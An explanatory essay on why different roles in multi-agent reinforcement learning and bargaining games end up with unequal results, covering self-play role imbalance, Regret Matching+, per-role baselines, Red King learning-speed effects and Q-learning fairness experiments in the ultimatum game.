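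A gap like this reinforces itself. Once the pursuer wins nearly every game, the evader practises mostly in positions that it is about to lose. Every move it tries there leads to the same result, so training provides little signal about which moves are better. A good counter-strategy may exist, but the evader has to find it by chance. If the counter-strategy takes four unusual moves in a row, and the policy tries each of them 10 percent of the time, the full sequence occurs on average once in 10,000 attempts.

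This problem does not depend on sharing parameters. *Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with separate networks for the two sides of *Tom & Jerry*, a video game in which one cat hunts four mice. The mice have to work together to push cheese into mouse holes and escape, and early in training they almost never won. Sun and colleagues add that the stronger side suffers too, because it is rarely in trouble and gradually forgets how to get out of it.

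The usual remedy is to give the losing role more practice. Hogg and colleagues raise the evader's share of practice by five percentage points after any round in which it wins less than half of its games, and lower the share otherwise. This kept the two roles much closer, though in a single training run. Sun and colleagues gave the mice between 50 and 80 percent of the computers that generate games, depending on who was winning, and sometimes made the game harder for the stronger side. The mice probably ended up ahead, since the final cat won a little over 40 percent of its games against them. The mice had received more resources, so the comparison wasn't even, but the result shows that a role can be hard to learn without being weak under the rules.

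Another remedy is to vary the opponent. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports that when agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one got ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked better, probably because some were weak enough for the trailing agent to beat.

### Thirteen characters, one model

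Wang (2024), in *Balancing the AI Strength of Roles in Self-Play Training with Regret Matching+*, used one model to play all 13 characters in a fighting game. Each character has its own moves, so each is a separate role. Wang gives two reasons why the model plays some characters better than others. The game's designers may have made some characters stronger, and some characters have simpler moves, which the model masters sooner.

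A high overall win rate can hide poor performance in some pairings of roles. In Wang's example, a game with ten roles has 100 pairings, and a model that wins every game in 90 of them and none in the other ten has a win rate of 90 percent.

Ordinary self-play gives every pairing the same share of the practice. Wang instead imagines a manager on the opposing side who cannot play but chooses the pairings, and who wants the model to lose. For each pairing, the manager keeps a running score R, the regret, and updates it after every match:

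R ← max(R + (ℓ − ℓ̄), 0)

Here ℓ is the model's recent loss rate in that pairing, and ℓ̄ is its average loss rate over all pairings, weighted by how often they come up. If the model loses 80 percent of its games in one pairing and 50 percent on average, that pairing's R rises by 0.3. If it loses 20 percent, R falls by 0.3, but never below zero. Most of the practice then goes to pairings in proportion to R, and a small part is spread evenly so that every pairing gets some. Game theorists call this update rule Regret Matching+.

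Wang trained one model each way for ten iterations and published the win rate for every pairing. The last two rows below show the average of those rates for each character.

| | Ordinary self-play | With Regret Matching+ |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance of win rates across pairings** | 0.0964 | 0.0554 |
| **Standard deviation** | 31 points | 24 points |
| **Weakest character's average win rate** | 15% | 31% |
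| **Strongest character's average win rate** | 72% | 66% |

The gap narrowed but remained large, and the weakest character changed. Character 1 won 15 percent of its games under ordinary self-play and 58 percent with Regret Matching+, while character 5 dropped from 60 percent to 31. The rules were the same both times, so character 1's weakness in the first model must have come largely from training. But with only one model of each kind, we can't tell how much of the change came from the method, because a second run of ordinary self-play might also have changed how the characters ranked.

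### Games with unequal sides

The rules of a wargame can favour one side. Palma, Santos and Dias (2025), in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used AlphaZero to train one network to play both sides. AlphaZero is a self-play method in which the network guides a search through possible moves. In their asymmetric scenario, player 1 has two infantry units, while player 2 has one and a line of mountains to defend.

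Against an opponent that moved at random, the network soon won 100 percent of its games as player 1 but never more than 35 percent as player 2, even with further training. Palma and colleagues suggest that player 2 mostly has to hold a good defensive position and wait for a mistake, so it rarely encounters a position from which it could try to win.

The 35 percent win rate understates how well the network played as player 2, because a player with half the units can often do no better than draw, and a win rate counts draws as failures. Against a scripted opponent that rushes for its objective, the network drew 70 percent of its games as player 2 and lost the rest, while a random player in the same role lost about 96 percent. When Palma and colleagues gave both sides two infantry units on a symmetric map, the gap between roles nearly vanished, and the network beat the scripted opponent in 77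 percent of games as player 1 and 81 percent as player 2. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the scenario, although the scenario may also have made player 2's role harder to learn.

In Tablut, an old Nordic board game, it is less clear which side should win. Sixteen attackers try to capture a king, while eight defenders try to escort him to a corner. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) gave each role its own outputs because they thought a single set would serve such different aims poorly. Their network processes the board in shared layers, and each role then has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates who will win.

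Despite its separate outputs, the network forgot some of what it had learned and began to do worse against its own earlier versions during training, a problem that Lees and Matiisen link to the asymmetry between the roles. The shared layers are a likely cause, since a change that improves the attacker's play can overwrite something the defender's play depended on. Three measures made training more stable: rotating the board at random, keeping twice as many past games to learn from, and playing a quarter of the training games against older versions, with the current network alternating between the roles.

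For the first 75 of 100 iterations, the network won roughly 70 to 80 percent of its games against past versions in either role. After that, its win rate rose to 86 percent as attacker and fell to 52 percent as defender. The defender may not have got worse, because the later tests also included stronger attackers. When the final network played itself, the attacker won about 65 percent of the games. Lees and Matiisen suggest that their rules favour the attacker or that defending is harder to learn, but they did not run the analysis that would distinguish between these explanations.

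### A separate baseline for each role

Liu and colleagues leave the amount of practice alone and change how training judges a result. They call their subtraction of each role's average reward role-conditioned advantage estimation. If b is the running average for a role and R is its reward in the latest game, the program computes

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

with α set to 0.95, so b moves 5 percent of the way towards each new result. A is the advantage. Training makes the moves from that game more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. The number subtracted from the reward is the baseline.

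Suppose the first mover wins 70 percent of games, there are no draws, and the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first mover's average reward is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second mover's is −0.4. A baseline shared by both roles would be 0.

| Result | Advantage with a common baseline | Advantage with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover wins** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **First mover loses** | −1 | −1.4 |
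| **Second mover wins** | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Second mover loses** | −1 | −0.6 |

With separate baselines, a win that the role made likely earns little credit, and a win against the odds earns more.

It may look as though this steers training towards the weaker role, but on average it does not. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the standard proof. If π(y) is the probability of response y and ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters change, the baseline's contribution to the expected update is

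b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the responses add up to 1, so a push that is equal for every response cancels out. The proof requires that the baseline b not depend on the response being judged. Liu and colleagues' program breaks this condition slightly, because it updates b with the current reward before subtracting b from that reward. Compared with subtracting the old baseline, this only multiplies A by 0.95, which makes every update 5 percent smaller without changing its direction.

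The benefit is less random variation in the updates. In the example, the average of A² falls from 1 to 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, so the variance of the updates falls by roughly 16 percent. If the first mover won 90 percent of games, the average would fall to 0.36.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing the baseline. In a zero-sum game this is nearly the same as using a common baseline, because the two roles' rewards cancel. The language model's written reasoning soon shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics problems dropped from 35 to 12 percent at around step 150. With role baselines, the reasoning stayed stable in length and performance improved. Liu and colleagues attributed the collapse to noisy updates.

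Noise may not be the whole explanation. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), a study of single learners, found that baselines can change the course of learning even when the variance is the same. In its account, a lower baseline makes a policy commit quickly to one action, while a higher one keeps it trying alternatives for longer. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also suggests that this effect may matter more than variance. In the 70 percent example, a common baseline is 0.4 too low for the first mover and 0.4 too high for the second. The first mover might then settle early on whatever it happened to be doing, while the second kept experimenting. This is a conjecture, since neither study looked at games with two roles.

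It could, however, explain why some later papers describe the problem as bias. For example, *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) says that a global baseline leads to biased gradients. This is wrong in the statistical sense, because a constant baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. But two procedures with the same expected update at every point can still take different paths, and one procedure may favour a role more often than the other does.

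Separate baselines do not reliably close the gap between roles either. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without separate baselines and scored each role against strong opponents on a normalised scale. For a model trained on tic-tac-toe, the gap between first and second mover was smaller with separate baselines (75 and 32) than without (83 and 31). For a model trained on a miniature form of poker, the gap was about the same with them (79 and 22) as without (75 and 20). In a larger poker game that the tic-tac-toe model had never practised, the gap was much wider with separate baselines (58 and 28) than without (51 and 50). The baselines mattered less for a model trained on a cooperative card game, in which the roles earn similar rewards.

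A separate baseline does not help a role that always loses. Every game gives a reward of −1, so the baseline settles at −1 and the advantage is 0. Wang and colleagues observed this loss of signal in language games whose outcomes had become one-sided. They changed the baseline so that rare outcomes count for more, which makes the policy more likely to repeat an unusual success.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

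The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the payoff that a role gets under perfect play. If a trained model plays against itself and gets more than this as the first mover, the excess comes from imperfect play.

Chess shows how large the excess can be. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports White's average score in games that AlphaZero played against itself, counting a draw as half a point. White scored 54.1 percent at the end of training, 51.8 percent when the program had one second per move and 50.8 percent when it had one minute. The fall toward 50 percent fits the common belief that perfect play leads to a draw. In a variant that lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White still scored 54 percent with a minute per move. Either the variant itself favours White or a minute isn't enough for AlphaZero to play it well.

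A role's apparent advantage also depends on how it is measured. According to *Fairer Chess* (2021), 98 percent of AlphaZero's games at a minute per move were draws, but White won 86 percent of the others. White's average score was therefore 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.86, or about 51 percent. A developer could truthfully report a nearly even game based on the average score, or an advantage of about six to one based on the decisive games.

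A self-play score doesn't show which role the model plays badly. Measuring that requires testing the model in each role against a perfect opponent. Suppose perfect play in a card game gives the first player 55 percent of the wins, and a trained model wins 70 percent as first player against itself. Against a perfect opponent, the model wins 53 percent as first player, 2 points below what perfect play would guarantee. As second player it wins 25 percent, 20 points below the 45 percent that perfect play would guarantee. The rules give the first player a modest advantage, and the model's poor play as second player adds much more.

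Few interesting games have a known perfect player, but a developer can freeze the model in one role and train a new opponent to beat it, then do the same for the other role. If the new opponents are as strong as possible, the sum of the model's two win rates falls short of 100 percent by its combined weakness in both roles. In the example, the win rates add up to 78 percent, so the combined weakness is 22 points. The developer can't divide those points between the roles without knowing the value of the game.

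Extra training gives a rougher test. In Tablut, the developer could train the defender alone against a frozen attacker, then let the attacker catch up, and repeat this until neither improves. If the defender then wins half the games, the earlier gap came from training. If the attacker keeps its lead, the rules probably favour it, although the defender may be missing a strategy that nobody has found.

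### From winning games to sharing gains

Nearly all of these experiments use zero-sum games, where an agent that gets less than its role's value could get more by playing better. In a bargaining problem, one role may get less than the other, as player 2 does under the Bach convention, even though a test for mistakes finds none in either role.

The remedies don't carry over well either. With own-reward training, separate baselines would settle at 3 and 2 under the Bach convention. Both advantages would then be 0, so nothing would push the players towards a more equal split. Extra practice for player 2 would mean more games against a partner who goes to Bach. The best reply to that partner is to go to Bach too, so player 2 would learn to give way more reliably.

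In one of the negotiation games that Wang and colleagues use, two players trade resources that they value differently, and whoever finishes with the more valuable inventory wins. A trade can leave both players better off and still count as a loss for one of them. Training agents to win this game rewards finishing ahead of the other player, which is a different skill from dividing a gain, so the game does not test sharing.

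The importance of a head start does carry over. Before a convention has formed, the player in the easier role may begin to insist while the other is still exploring, and giving way then becomes the other's best reply. Freeborn's simulated bargainers got stuck with unequal splits in much this way, although luck rather than difficulty decided who got ahead. But a player that learns faster may also adapt faster to the other's demands, which could reduce its share.

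## Does the side that learns faster get more or less?

A role that learns quickly can end up with less than one that learns slowly, because the quick learner is the first to adjust to the other side's demands. Economists found an early example in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

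A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player would choose its best action at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The game also has many other equilibria. For example, if the responder refuses anything under 40 percent, the proposer's best offer is 40 percent. The responder then loses nothing by being ready to refuse lower offers, because the proposer never makes them.

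### Why responders are slow to accept

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked which of these equilibria trial-and-error learning would reach. Their smallest model allows only two offers. A high offer pays each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer pays the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. Let h be the proportion of proposers who make the high offer and a the proportion of responders who would accept the low one. The replicator equations are then

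h′ = h(1 − h)(2 − 3a)

a′ = a(1 − a)(1 − h).

Proposers move towards the high offer as long as responders would accept fewer than two thirds of low ones. A responder always does better by accepting a low offer than by rejecting it, but receives one in only some games, so the average gain from accepting low offers is 1 − h, where h is the share of offers that are high. As low offers become rare, responders almost stop learning to accept them.

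The outcome therefore depends on which side learns faster. Suppose half the proposers start with the high offer and half the responders would accept the low one. If both sides learn at the same speed, high offers rise to 59 percent, but by then responders accept two thirds of low offers, and the proposers go back to low offers until nobody makes a high one. If responders learn five times more slowly, all the proposers switch to the high offer while responders would still accept only 60 percent of low ones. A low offer would then earn 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 on average, which is less than 2. The slow responders get 2 each and the fast ones get 1, with the turning point at a speed ratio of about four. (These figures are a calculation from the equations, not results that Gale and colleagues report.)

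Such an outcome is fragile if a few proposers keep making low offers by mistake. Each mistake makes responders more inclined to accept, and acceptance could eventually rise above two thirds. Gale and colleagues therefore added errors on both sides, in which a player picks up behaviour suited to some other game. In the small model, high offers survive if responders make more than about 5.8 times as many errors as proposers. The errors then pull responders towards accepting half of all low offers, and responders learn too little from the rare low offers to counteract this.

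Responders may well make more errors, because players are less careful when little depends on their choice, and a responder who rejects a small offer loses little. The equivalent in a trained policy would be a difference in reward so small that random variation in the updates hides it.

In the full model, the players divide 40 units and each responder has a minimum it will accept. Starting from an even spread of policies, proposers settled on an offer of 9 units when responders made more errors than proposers did, and on 7 when both sides made errors at the same rate. When proposers made at least ten times as many errors as responders, the offer fell to between 1 and 3. Gale and colleagues then let each side's error rate depend on how much it had at stake. Responders made 2 to 3.5 times as many errors as proposers, and the offer was 9 units in all 16 settings.

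They warn against attaching importance to the number itself, because it depends on the kind of errors the players make. For example, the equilibrium offer falls if confused responders tend to accept tiny offers. The argument fails for learners that switch to the better action at once, however small the gain, because responders would start accepting low offers immediately.

### How people learn the game

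Responders also learn slowly in simpler models. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated players who add each payoff to the weight of the action that earned it, as Freeborn's bargainers did. A responder who accepts an offer of 5 percent adds 0.05 to the weight of accepting it, while a proposer whose even split is accepted adds 0.5 to the weight of that offer.

Roth and Erev compared the simulations with experiments on people in three games. In each game, the subgame-perfect equilibrium gives one player almost everything. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object. By the tenth round, about 40 to 70 percent of bids were at the highest possible price, depending on the country. In the best-shot game, where two players can each pay for a shared good and only the larger contribution counts, people also approached the equilibrium.

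In the ultimatum game, people stayed far from the equilibrium. The most common proposal in the first round was an even split in all four countries studied. By the tenth round it was still even in the United States and Slovenia, but proposers most often asked for 60 percent in Israel and for 55 or 60 percent in Japan. The simulated players also stayed far from the equilibrium, but only in this game. When Roth and Erev started the simulations from each country's first-round behaviour, the simulated groups drifted apart much as the real ones had. Learning can therefore account for much of the drift, but the model takes the starting behaviour as given.

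To test whether relative learning speed matters, Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, varied how much experience proposers and responders accumulated. Learning models predict that proposers stop making small offers before responders stop refusing them, which would explain why earlier experiments had not observed responders learning to accept. Varying the amount of experience allowed Cooper and colleagues to observe responders learning to accept small offers for the first time.

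Other evidence suggests that people also refuse offers for reasons unrelated to slow learning. Cooper and Dutcher, in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled results from earlier experiments and found that responders became more likely to reject low offers as they gained experience. Responders were also less likely to accept an offer if the previous one had been larger. Both patterns fit a preference for reciprocity better than they fit adaptive learning. An agent whose only reward is its share of the money has no such preference, so slow learning may explain Q-learning agents' refusals better than people's.

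### The Red King

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that when two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Biologists had long assumed that faster evolution is an advantage, which they call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. That assumption makes sense for a parasite and its host, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

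In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution keeps a species from changing its behaviour quickly, which lets it commit to a threat. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, illustrates this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers head towards each other in a game of chicken, and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver, who can still turn, then has to do so to avoid a crash.

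An extreme case shows when this kind of commitment helps. Suppose one side of Bach or Stravinsky adapts at once while the other hardly changes. The slow side starts by insisting on its favourite concert with probability s, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If s is above 3/5, the equilibrium chance of insisting, the fast side gives way and the slow side learns to insist every time. If s is below 3/5, the fast side insists and the slow side learns to give way. The slow side therefore gets its favourite concert only 40 percent of the time, which makes its slowness a handicap.

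Suppose each player loses c when both insist. Insisting then earns the fast side 3(1 − s) − cs, while giving way still earns 2s, so the equilibrium chance of insisting, p*, falls from 3/5 to 3/(5 + c). The slow side wins with probability 1 − p*.

| Cost to each player when both insist | p* | Slow side wins |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3/5 | 40% |
| **1** | 1/2 | 50% |
| **4** | 1/3 | 67% |
| **10** | 1/5 | 80% |

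These percentages illustrate a limiting case and are not results from training. A smaller gap in speed should bring them closer to 50. The fast side responds first, so it concedes if the other side seems likely to insist and takes the better outcome if the other side seems likely to give way. If a collision carries a large penalty, even a moderate chance that the other side will insist is enough to make the fast side concede.

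Bergstrom and Lachmann's game has the same structure. Each side gets 2 under its preferred arrangement and 1 under the other's. Each gets 0 if both insist and k if both give way. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists with probability (2 − k)/(3 − k). This is 3/5 when k = 1/2, as in Bach or Stravinsky, and 1/3 when k = 3/2, as when the penalty for a collision is 4. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the original result that more starting points lead to the slow side's favourite than to the fast side's if k is above 1, and fewer do if k is below 1.

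The uniform starting chance is the least realistic part of the illustration, because an untrained agent usually chooses between its actions about evenly. At s = 1/2, a much faster learner should win almost every run of Bach or Stravinsky, and a much slower one should win almost every run if the penalty for a collision is more than 1. Smaller differences in speed also matter, because two equal learners that start at p = q = 1/2 are exactly on the line between the two outcomes. Under the replicator equations, making player 1 learn 10 percent faster has about the same effect as starting with p + q at 1.005, which leads to Bach. Luck during training can easily outweigh so small an effect, so Bach would probably be more common across seeds but not the result of every run.

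### What kind of speed, and over how long

Veller and colleagues simulated four factors that can slow evolution, one at a time. The two populations differed tenfold in generation time, mutation rate, population size or the strength of selection, which is how much payoffs affect reproduction. Over 50 generations, differences in the strength of selection most affected which side did better, while differences in mutation rate had no visible effect.

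Over 50,000 generations, the results for selection strength and population size reversed. Weaker selection was an advantage with k = 1/2 and a disadvantage with k = 3/2. This happened because populations occasionally leave a convention when some members drift into behaviour with lower payoffs, and they drift more easily under weaker selection. When k is 3/2, the usual way out is for the side that gets 2 to start giving way. The side under weaker selection does this more readily, so it loses its favourite convention more often. When k is 1/2, the usual way out is for the side that gets 1 to start insisting, so weaker selection helps a side escape the convention it likes less.

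In large populations under strong selection, these escapes take so long that only the short-run result matters. The same is probably true of most trained agents, which explore little by the end of training and not at all once the developer freezes them. An agent that keeps learning and exploring after release might behave more like the long-run model.

Other features of the game can also reverse the effect, so knowing which role learns faster is not enough to predict which will do better. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that a reward mechanism, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can each turn one effect into the other. In *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Wolfram Demonstrations Project), the slower species has the advantage when the two species interact in pairs, but the faster one has it in a five-player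 game with the same difference in speed.

### Agents with different learning rates

The learning rate of a reinforcement learning agent is a number that sets the size of its updates. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, studied agents that each reduce their own cost by the rule

xᵢ ← xᵢ − γᵢgᵢ.

Here xᵢ is agent i's current choice, gᵢ is the rate at which its cost rises as xᵢ increases, and γᵢ is its learning rate. Changing the learning rates doesn't move an equilibrium, because gᵢ is zero there for every agent. But it can move the boundary between starting points that lead to one equilibrium and those that lead to another. The faster agent tends to reach its best reply early and then adjust to the slower one. Chasnov and colleagues compare the faster agent to a follower and the slower one to a leader,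 and conclude that the slower agent has an advantage.

The clearest example from Chasnov and colleagues shows that unequal learning rates can move the boundary between the starting points that lead to each equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the faster learner benefits. Two agents choose points on a circle, and each wants to be near its own preferred point and far from the other agent. One agent had a learning rate of 0.171 and the other 0.017. From two starting points that the paper highlights, agents with equal rates always reached the same equilibrium, while unequal rates changed which equilibrium they reached. That change made both agents worse off. According to the cost formulas, their costs rose from −0.97 and −1.70 at the equilibrium that equal learners reached to −0.32 and −1.29 at the other stable equilibrium.

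Another example is closer to a bargaining problem. Four simulated particles have to cross a circle without colliding, using little fuel. Each starts with the plan that would be best for it if it were alone, which amounts to insisting. The particles reached different equilibria depending on which learned more slowly. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that an agent might choose to learn slowly so that it deviates less from its original plan. This fits the limiting case, in which a slow side that begins by insisting makes the fast side give way. They show only two such outcomes, so the example does not establish how often learning slowly helps.

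### When a minority learns faster

Two groups of people can also differ in how quickly they learn to deal with each other, even if their members are equally able. The philosopher Justin Bruner pointed out that minority members meet majority members much more often than majority members meet them. In a population of 20 with two minority members, 18 of every 19 random encounters for a minority member are with the majority, while only 2 of every 19 for a majority member are with the minority. The minority therefore adapts to the majority faster, and in Bruner's models this can leave it with less. O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect.

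To test whether the effect depends on Bruner's equations, O'Connor simulated individuals who divide 10 units in pairs. Each can demand a low amount L, an equal share of 5, or a high amount 10 − L, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. Players can tell which group a partner belongs to. They remember the last few demands that partners from each group made and choose the best reply to them.

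With L at 3, 4 or 4.5, the majority became more likely to get the high share as its proportion of the population grew. At some settings with L = 4.5, this outcome was almost certain. With L at 1 or 2, the minority had the advantage instead, but it was small because most runs ended in an even split.

We can see why by working out the best first move against a partner who is equally likely to make any of the three demands. The low demand always succeeds and earns L. The high demand succeeds a third of the time and earns (10 − L)/3 on average. With L = 4, these are 4 and 2, so a fast learner starts by asking for little, and the slow side then learns to ask for more. With L = 2, they are 2 and 2.67, so a fast learner prefers the high demand to the low one. The two are equal at L = 2.5, which is between the values where O'Connor found the two effects. (At L = 2 the even demand is better than either,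 at 3.33, which helps explain the many even splits.)

Three changes to the model made the outcome worse for the minority. In the first, players were risk-averse, so they valued a small certain amount more highly. In the second, players sometimes opened with a high demand against a group they had not met before. With L = 3 and a majority of 90 percent, raising the probability of this opening from zero to one increased the majority's chance of getting the high share from 20 to about 85 percent. In the third, some players began by following an existing norm that favoured the majority. Each change made an early concession more likely to be the minority's best reply, and each could turn a minority advantage at L = 2 into a disadvantage.

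Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the idea with people in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*. They ran 14 trials of a repeated bargaining game with 112 participants, divided into groups of different sizes. Members of the smaller groups tended to end up with less. Because the people in a trial learn from one another, the experiment provides 14 group results rather than 112 independent ones. It supports the prediction that minorities can lose out in this way, but it does not show how much of the disadvantage of real minorities comes from learning speed.

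Population training can reproduce the same imbalance. If a developer trains one buyer policy against nine separate seller policies, the buyer plays nine games for every one that each seller plays, so with equal learning rates it adapts faster than any of them. O'Connor adds that groups with longer memories react more slowly, because a few recent encounters are a smaller share of what they remember. A policy that learns from a longer record of past games may adapt slowly for the same reason.

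### What equal learning rates leave unequal

The size of the rewards affects how fast each role learns, even when a developer trains one policy in both roles with one learning rate and the same number of games in each. The asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky gives player 1 a reward of 4 and player 2 a reward of 1 at Bach, and gives each player 2 at Stravinsky. If both players start by choosing at random, player 1 gets 1 more on average by choosing Bach instead of Stravinsky, while player 2 gets only 0.5 more by choosing Stravinsky instead of Bach. Player 1's behaviour therefore changes twice as fast under own-reward training. Failing to coordinate carries no penalty beyond the lost reward in this game, so the faster learner has the advantage, and the replicator equations lead from this start to Bach.

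Halving player 1's rewards only changes their units, but it would remove player 1's lead and leave the same starting point balanced between the two concerts. The units a developer chooses for the rewards can therefore determine which convention the agents learn. Rescaling each role's rewards to have the same spread would prevent this, but using separate baselines would not, because they leave the spread unchanged.

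Two roles can get equal playing time but unequal practice at the choices that matter. A proposer makes an offer in every game, but a responder can learn what accepting a low offer is worth only when it receives one. If proposers make low offers in one game out of 100, then over 100 games the responder gets one chance to learn this, while the proposer gets 100 chances to learn about making offers.

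An agent in a harder role, as the evader was in the game of tag, may also learn more slowly. Whether slow learning helps or hurts the agent depends on how it acts in the meantime. A seller that has not yet learned to make counter-offers accepts whatever the buyer proposes, and a fast-learning buyer will soon propose less. But a seller that already holds out for a high price and is slow to learn when to lower it may teach the buyer to pay more.

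An experimenter could separate the effect of learning speed from that of difficulty by lowering the learning rate for one role in Bach or Stravinsky, training 100 seeds, and then training another 100 with a collision penalty of 4. If speed matters as these models predict, the slower role should get its favourite concert in fewer than half of the first 100 runs and more than half of the second 100.

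## When do agents that meet repeatedly learn to share equally?

An agent that meets the same partner again and can see what happened last time has more options than one that treats every game as new. It can refuse a poor offer now to get a better one later, or alternate between Bach and Stravinsky. Either strategy can produce equal shares without a coin toss or hidden roles. Simple self-interested learners often learn to split money evenly, but they seldom learn to take turns.

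### Even offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, responders who learn slowly can get more, because proposers give up low offers before responders learn to accept them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, found even splits that depend on patience instead. Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table. Each row is a state, meaning what the agent can observe, and each column is an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest entry in its row, and 1 percent of the time it picks at random. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

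Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the highest entry in the new state's row. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the latest result. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward in the next round counts for 90 percent of its value, and one in the round after that counts for 81 percent.

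The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of a sum of 1. The responder, without seeing the offer, picks one of the same three numbers as the least it will accept. The two agents swap roles every round, and each has one table for proposing and another for responding. The state is the pair of choices from the previous round, so each table has nine rows.

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), about 85 percent of play ended at the even split when the learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9. Nearly all the rest ended at the 0.3 offer. These figures are averages over 100 runs, and a pair that has settled on one split tends to keep it. The 85 percent therefore mostly reflects the share of pairs that settled on the even split, while responders in the other pairs get 0.3 every round.

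Zheng and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated the experiment with roles drawn at random and with roles that never changed, so learning to offer half does not seem to depend on each agent also having to play the responder. Rotation gives an agent little reason to care about the split anyway, because two agents that swap roles every round average 0.5 each whether the offer is always 0.3 or always 0.5. A responder's table records only what happens to responders, and for a responder 0.5 is better than 0.3 even if that agent never proposes.

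### Why holding out pays

Learning has two phases. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds, the agents drop choices that rarely lead to a deal. Against a partner who picks at random, a responder that demands 0.8 earns 0.27 on average, and one that accepts anything earns 0.53. A proposer earns 0.33 on average by offering 0.5, 0.23 by offering 0.3 and 0.2 by offering 0.8. The extreme choices disappear, and three combinations remain: an even offer to a responder that demands it, an even offer to a responder that would accept 0.3, and an offer of 0.3 to a responder that accepts it.

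In the second phase, the proposer also stops offering an even split to an undemanding responder. The responder gets 0.5 whatever minimum it sets, so it has no reason to raise its minimum, and the proposer eventually finds that the responder also accepts 0.3. Once offers fall to 0.3, the responder sometimes tries demanding 0.5, the deal fails, and both get nothing. Sometimes the proposer then raises its offer and the pair stays at the even split. Otherwise the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Zheng and colleagues found that this branching happens early, and that exploration rarely changes the agents' preferences once they have formed.

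A responder gains from refusing a low offer only if it gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose one refusal permanently moves a proposer's offer from 0.3 to 0.5. A responder that keeps accepting 0.3 each round collects 0.3/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. A responder that refuses once gets nothing that round and 0.5 in every later round, worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if γ is above 0.6. Zheng and colleagues found the low and even splits about equally common at a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12. With a low offer of 0.45, the calculated break-even point rises to 0.9, and they again found the two splits roughly equally common at that discount factor. These close matches may be partly luck, since one refusal does not always change the proposer's offer. With a low offer of 0.1, nearly every pair ended at the even split.

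In this calculation, the responder holds out when the next higher offer is large enough to make up for a missed deal, whether or not that offer is an equal split. In every version of the experiment, the next higher offer was half. So these agents probably haven't learned anything about equality, and many pairs might well have stopped at 0.4 or 0.45 if those offers had been available.

Impatient responders never hold out for a larger share. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, every pair ended at the low split. Even when agents are patient, the even split is not secure at a learning rate of 0.9, because each new result nearly wipes out what the agent had learned. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a similar pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two Q-learners cooperate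 and earn nearly the same if they are patient and slow to forget, but one earns noticeably more than the other near the settings where cooperation gives way to defection.

### What the proposer has to see

Zhang and colleagues extended the ultimatum experiment in September 2026, keeping each agent's role fixed. They first gave both agents an extra reward for equal payoffs. As the weight of this reward grew, equal splits rose from 85 percent of offers to nearly all of them. At moderate weights, the responders went back to accepting offers of 0.3. This barely reduced their payoffs, because proposers had almost stopped making such offers.

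In a further test, the proposer could see its own last offer but no longer the responder's last demand, and it was rewarded only for money. When the responder was also rewarded only for money, equal offers disappeared completely. They returned only when the responder had a strong enough reward for equality.

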